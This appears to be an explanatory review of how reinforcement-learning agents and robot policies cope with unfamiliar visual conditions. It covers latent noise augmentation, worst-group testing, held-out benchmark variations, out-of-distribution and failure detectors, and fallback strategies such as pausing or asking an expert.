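A newer method leaves the images unchanged. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first studied how a new appearance changes an encoder's output. They built a platform game in which they could change the background, add lookalike characters or alter the player's appearance without changing the task. In all three cases, between 85% and 96% of the shift in the average output lay along the ten directions in which the output had varied most during training, so the new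 scenes mainly shifted familiar features to unfamiliar values.

Their method therefore adds noise along those directions while the agent trains:

ẑ = z + Σ pᵢ · σᵢ · εᵢ · vᵢ

Here z is the encoder's output, vᵢ is one of the main directions, σᵢ is the normal spread along it, εᵢ is a random number and pᵢ sets the strength. If the spread is 2 and the strength is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8. In the platform game, adding this noise raised the best average return by up to 20% over PPO. Adding equal noise in every direction made agents perform worse than adding none.

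PPO with this noise beat plain PPO on all five Procgen games, but no method in the comparison was best on every game. PPO with the noise had the highest score of ten methods in Bigfish, and SGQN did about as well as it did in Plunder. CTRL, which is related to bisimulation in that it groups scenes by similar behaviour, was clearly best in Heist. The best noise settings differed between games, so a designer would have to search for them for a new task.

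The noise makes the agent tolerant of disturbances along familiar directions, without separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. Those directions may carry both, which probably explains why too much noise lowers the return. The advantage of adding noise also shrinks when a change, such as inverting all the colours, produces features outside those directions.

An encoder pretrained on a large, varied collection of images is more likely to recognize an object in new surroundings. Zelezetsky and colleagues tested DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, without training it on the task. Mild and moderate changes of scene shifted its output mainly along familiar directions too, and the pattern weakened only under the strongest changes. They did not test how well an agent would act on this output.

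Pretraining doesn't determine which recognizable features a policy will use. The robot policy π0, for example, was pretrained but still learned to choose its task based on the camera's viewpoint.

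## How should agents be tested and monitored for unfamiliar conditions?

Operators rarely know in advance which part of a scene will change, so before deployment it is best to test an agent on many kinds of change that it was not trained on and to report the results for each kind separately. During operation, a monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs or signs of failure and trigger a fallback, such as stopping a robot. But a monitor that detects only novelty will miss cases where a spurious cue fails in a scene that looks familiar.

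### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a car has to find a charging post. In 950 of 1,000 test episodes, a blue sign stands beside the post, and in the other 50 it stands somewhere else. One car drives to the sign. Another looks for the post but gets lost in 10% of episodes, regardless of where the sign is.

| | Sign at the post (950 episodes) | Sign elsewhere (50 episodes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
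| Car that follows the sign | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Car that looks for the post | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The car that uses the shortcut has the higher average score. But in a town where the sign stands at the post only half the time, it would succeed in 50% of episodes and the other car in 90%. Reporting the worst group's score alongside the average reveals this problem before the car reaches such a town.

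Worst-group scores can also be used in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that training a strongly regularized classifier on its worst group's loss raised worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that this method needs a group label for every training and validation example. A tester needs labels only for the test episodes, but must already suspect that a particular cue affects the agent before grouping episodes by it.

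Results for a known group can also hide worse performance on part of that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest group in image-recognition tests, and one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 35%.

Small groups give noisy scores. If an agent truly succeeds 90% of the time, its score over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 4 points. With 20 such groups, the lowest score would typically be only a little above 80% by chance alone. Testers should therefore run extra episodes in rare groups instead of sampling all groups in their natural proportions.

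Robot tests show that an average can hide large differences between conditions. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes the four original kinds of change in LIBERO-Pro, a set of variations on the LIBERO household tasks: swapping the objects' positions, replacing an object with one of another colour or size, rewording the instruction, and asking for a different task in the same scene. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) reports success rates for the policy π0.5 with and without a method that steers its behaviour.

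| | Positions swapped | Object replaced | New wording | Different task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.6% | 86.5% | 96.4% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 with steering | 37.4% | 71.9% | 79.9% | 45.9% | 58.8% |

Judging by the average, steering did nothing. In fact it raised the worst score from 26.0% to 37.4% and lowered success with new wording by 16.5 points. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a reasoning model beats π0.5 by 9 points on average, 62.1% to 53.3%, but by 57 points on the worst kind of change, 57.4% to 0.75%. (π0.5's lowest score differs greatly between the two papers, so such figures are comparable only within one of them.)

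### Building a set of held-out variations

A test set should include kinds of change that were absent from training, as well as new examples of familiar kinds. If developers train an agent with three wall colours and test it with a fourth, they learn how it handles a new colour but not how it handles a moved camera. HackAtari's altered games provide such variations, and robotics now has several more sources of them.

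Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, built 8,000 pairs of simulated robot runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same state and repeat the same actions until a chosen moment, when something changes in one of them, such as the target's position, the camera angle or the lighting. Comparing the two runs separates failures that follow the change from those that would have happened anyway. The researchers selected the cases without looking at any policy's results. Keeping only cases that defeated one policy would have made that policy look unfairly weak.

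The pairs also make it possible to measure how often a policy fails after the change in cases it could otherwise solve, which is more informative than the drop in its average success rate. Of 14 policies, SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it failed in 56.1% of the cases it could otherwise solve. MolmoAct2 had a larger drop, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but failed in only 20.8% of such cases.

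Every test variation has to leave the task solvable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 22 kinds of change before a run and 20 during it. Reviewers checked almost 20,000 recorded runs over six rounds and corrected or removed invalid cases.

Changes can also do more harm together than separately. For one pair of changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0, five policies scored between 69.6% and 99.2% when each change occurred alone, but between 9.2% and 12.9% when both occurred. This may be a real weakness that tests of single changes miss. However, the low scores are close to the 12.5% a policy would get by solving one of the eight test tasks and failing the rest. All five policies may have fallen to similar scores because the combination made most of the tasks impossible.

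### What happens when developers train on the test

Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus with more than 20,000 successful training runs in varied scenes. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports how training on such data affects the score.

| Model | LIBERO-Plus score, standard training | LIBERO-Plus score, LIBERO-Plus data added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| MemoryVLA++ | 73.1% | 82.7% |

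*StarVLA-α* follows the official procedure, which allows training only on the standard tasks, because the test is meant to measure transfer to changed scenes. Adding data from outside those tasks made more difference than the choice of model, so a ranking that mixed the two kinds of training would mainly show which models had used the extra data.

The improvement from training on LIBERO-Plus data did not carry over to the changes that a different test, LIBERO-Pro2.0, makes before a run. Under those changes, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 59.2% with the extra data and 59.3% without it. The model trained with the extra data had scored 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes, but it scored only 45.0% in LIBERO-Pro2.0's observation category, which includes camera changes. The model trained without that data scored 49.7% in the same category.

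Holding out tasks doesn't fully test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar conditions. LIBERO-Pro2.0 reserves 8 of its 40 tasks for testing but provides the same kinds of change for training on the other 32. After its designers trained π0.5 on five families of change, its average success rate on the reserved tasks rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Two thirds of that gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered camera calibration, success reached only 20.8%. The policy had learned to handle particular kinds of change in new tasks, which is little evidence of how it would handle a kind it wasn't trained on.

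Developers can also overfit an agent to a published test without training on the test, by repeatedly choosing whichever design scores best. An operator therefore needs some test variations that the developers have never seen, and has to replace them once their results have influenced the design.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No test set covers every condition, so an operator may also want a warning when conditions differ from those in training. Detectors commonly use one of three signals.

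One is distance from the training data. For a single reading x, the score is

((x − μ) / σ)²

where μ is the average in training and σ the usual spread. If a spacecraft's tilt averages 0 degrees with a spread of 5, a tilt of 15 degrees scores 9. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many readings and takes account of how they normally vary together.

Another signal is disagreement among several networks that each learn from a different sample of the same experience and predict what will happen next. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little, so the variance of their predictions serves as the unfamiliarity score.

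Detectors can also use prediction error. A model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states. This can reveal a faulty engine even when each position looks normal on its own.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine, 166 steps into each 500-step run. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a step after the fault as more abnormal than the same step of a normal run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the faulty ones. The delay is based on each detector's own threshold and can't exceed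 the 334 steps left after the fault begins.

| Signal | Ranking score | False-alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 0.649 | 74% | 109 steps |
| Disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 steps |
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |

Of these four, prediction error gave the best ranking but the latest warning. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal data, which keeps false alarms rare but lets many faults continue undetected for most of the run.

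Detection was again weaker for some groups than these averages suggest. The best detector for noisy sensors had a ranking score of 0.999, while the best one for a change in the effect of a single engine had 0.636. It also matters whether a detector's scores are compared with those from the same step of a normal run. One detector's scores rose towards the end of every run, with or without a fault, and its ranking score fell from 0.901 to 0.539 once Mittag and colleagues corrected for this.

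The results come from one simple environment in which the agent receives eight numbers, so they may not apply to camera images. Other recent work reduces the computation detectors need or makes them more dependable. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses two statistics where an earlier method used hundreds, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) provides a statistical guarantee on the detection rate. Both still measure how unfamiliar a situation is rather than how likely the agent is to fail.

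### When every input looks familiar

If the car with the blue sign had trained on the same mix of towns it was tested on, the sign would have been misplaced in 5% of them. A detector fitted to those towns would probably treat a misplaced sign as normal, even though the car fails whenever it meets one. The bookshelf robot had a similar problem, because the background and the arrangements of books were all familiar and only their pairing misled it.

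According to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when they appear in a context that an image classifier associates with a known class. *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024) reports that a large change in how the world works can produce only a modest change in the data a detector receives.

The most direct test with a reinforcement-learning agent used CoinRun. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help. Whenever it asked, an expert agent trained with coins in random places supplied the action. In one group of methods, the agent asked when its action probabilities showed uncertainty.

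Any help improved the score, but the agent usually asked too late, at the far right wall after it had run past the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector on either the screen or the agent's internal features. It worked better on the internal features, but even then it did only about as well as asking at random moments, and the methods based on action probabilities did worse.

To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers on the test levels themselves, which an operator could not do. The helper that received the screen asked for the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The helper that received the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.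 If so, no monitor that relies on those features alone can detect that the coin has moved. A monitor that observes the scene directly does receive that information, but a coin covers so few pixels that a general novelty detector may still miss it.

Novelty detectors also flag runs in which the agent succeeds. Agia tested a robot policy that closes boxes, using boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but three detectors that measured distance from familiar images flagged every run.

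### Predicting failure directly

An agent can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones, so some monitors look for signs of failure instead of novelty. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. The policy plans several actions ahead and replans before finishing them, so consecutive plans overlap. One part, STAC, measures how much the overlapping actions change from plan to plan, adds up the changes, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile for successful runs. The other part uses a vision-language model to check a video of the run for whether the robot is making progress.

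On the unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes. But when a robot failed smoothly, for example by drifting steadily the wrong way, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased false alarms by 7 percentage points. An agent that follows a misleading cue may well move smoothly to the wrong place, as the CoinRun agents did, so checking progress matters most for that kind of failure.

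In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared more monitors on four policies. SAFE is a classifier trained on the policy's internal features from successful and failed runs. ReAP is trained on camera images from such runs, and also predicts how risky the scene will look after the robot carries out its next planned actions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Random guessing would score 50%.

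| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing plans (STAC alone) | – | 57.8% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unfamiliar observations (RND) | 71.5% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 58.5% |
| Failure classifier (SAFE) | 68.7% | 86.9% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| ReAP | 77.0% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

STAC had strong results with Agia's policies but did little better than guessing here, so an operator can't assume that a monitor will work as well on a different robot. ReAP was the most consistent of these four monitors. It warned earlier than the novelty detector with all four policies, though only slightly earlier with π0 and Fast-WAM. In failed π0.5 runs, its first alarm came on average 31% of the way through, compared with 64% for the novelty detector (counting a missed failure as 100%).

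A failure classifier can also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, because it learns what failure looks like from past runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested one such classifier, SAFE, on a physical robot with new objects, clutter and lighting. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while a monitor that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised SAFE's score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for calling every run a failure. These scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold may do better.

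Variations made for testing an agent are also useful for building a monitor. The operator then needs a separate set of variations to test the monitor, just as a policy needs to be tested on variations it wasn't trained on.

### Fallbacks and false alarms

After an alarm, an agent can slow down, stop or ask a person. Slowing down gives a slow monitor time to respond. The vision-language model in Sentinel, for example, took 14 seconds on average. Stopping suits a robot arm above a table better than a car in fast traffic.

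A fallback needs testing with the policy it will interrupt. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested three fallbacks on five policies after conditions changed during a run. Pausing raised the success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points. For π0.5, success reached 92.7%, close to its normal 93.3%, perhaps because some of the disturbances, such as delays, soon passed. But pausing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.7 points. Returning the robot to its earlier pose made little difference to the other four policies and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 31.6 points. Replaying actions from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five.

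Even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. It gives 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The monitor is worth using if a failure is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, but not if it is only five times as harmful, because the false alarms then do more harm than the prevented failures would have.

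Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, build this cost into the score for agents that can hand control to an expert. For each step under the expert's control, the reward is

reward − α · (the expert's average reward per step)

With α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero. With a small α, handing over control often is worthwhile. The score combines results over a range of α because operators differ in how much they value an expert's time.

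The harder problem is choosing a rule for when an agent should ask an expert for help without knowing the new conditions in advance. Danesh and colleagues simulated such conditions by training a deliberately weak agent on only a few tasks and having the fully trained agent act as the expert. They used this simulation to select among candidate rules, then tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best achievable rule, which they estimated by training directly on the test conditions.
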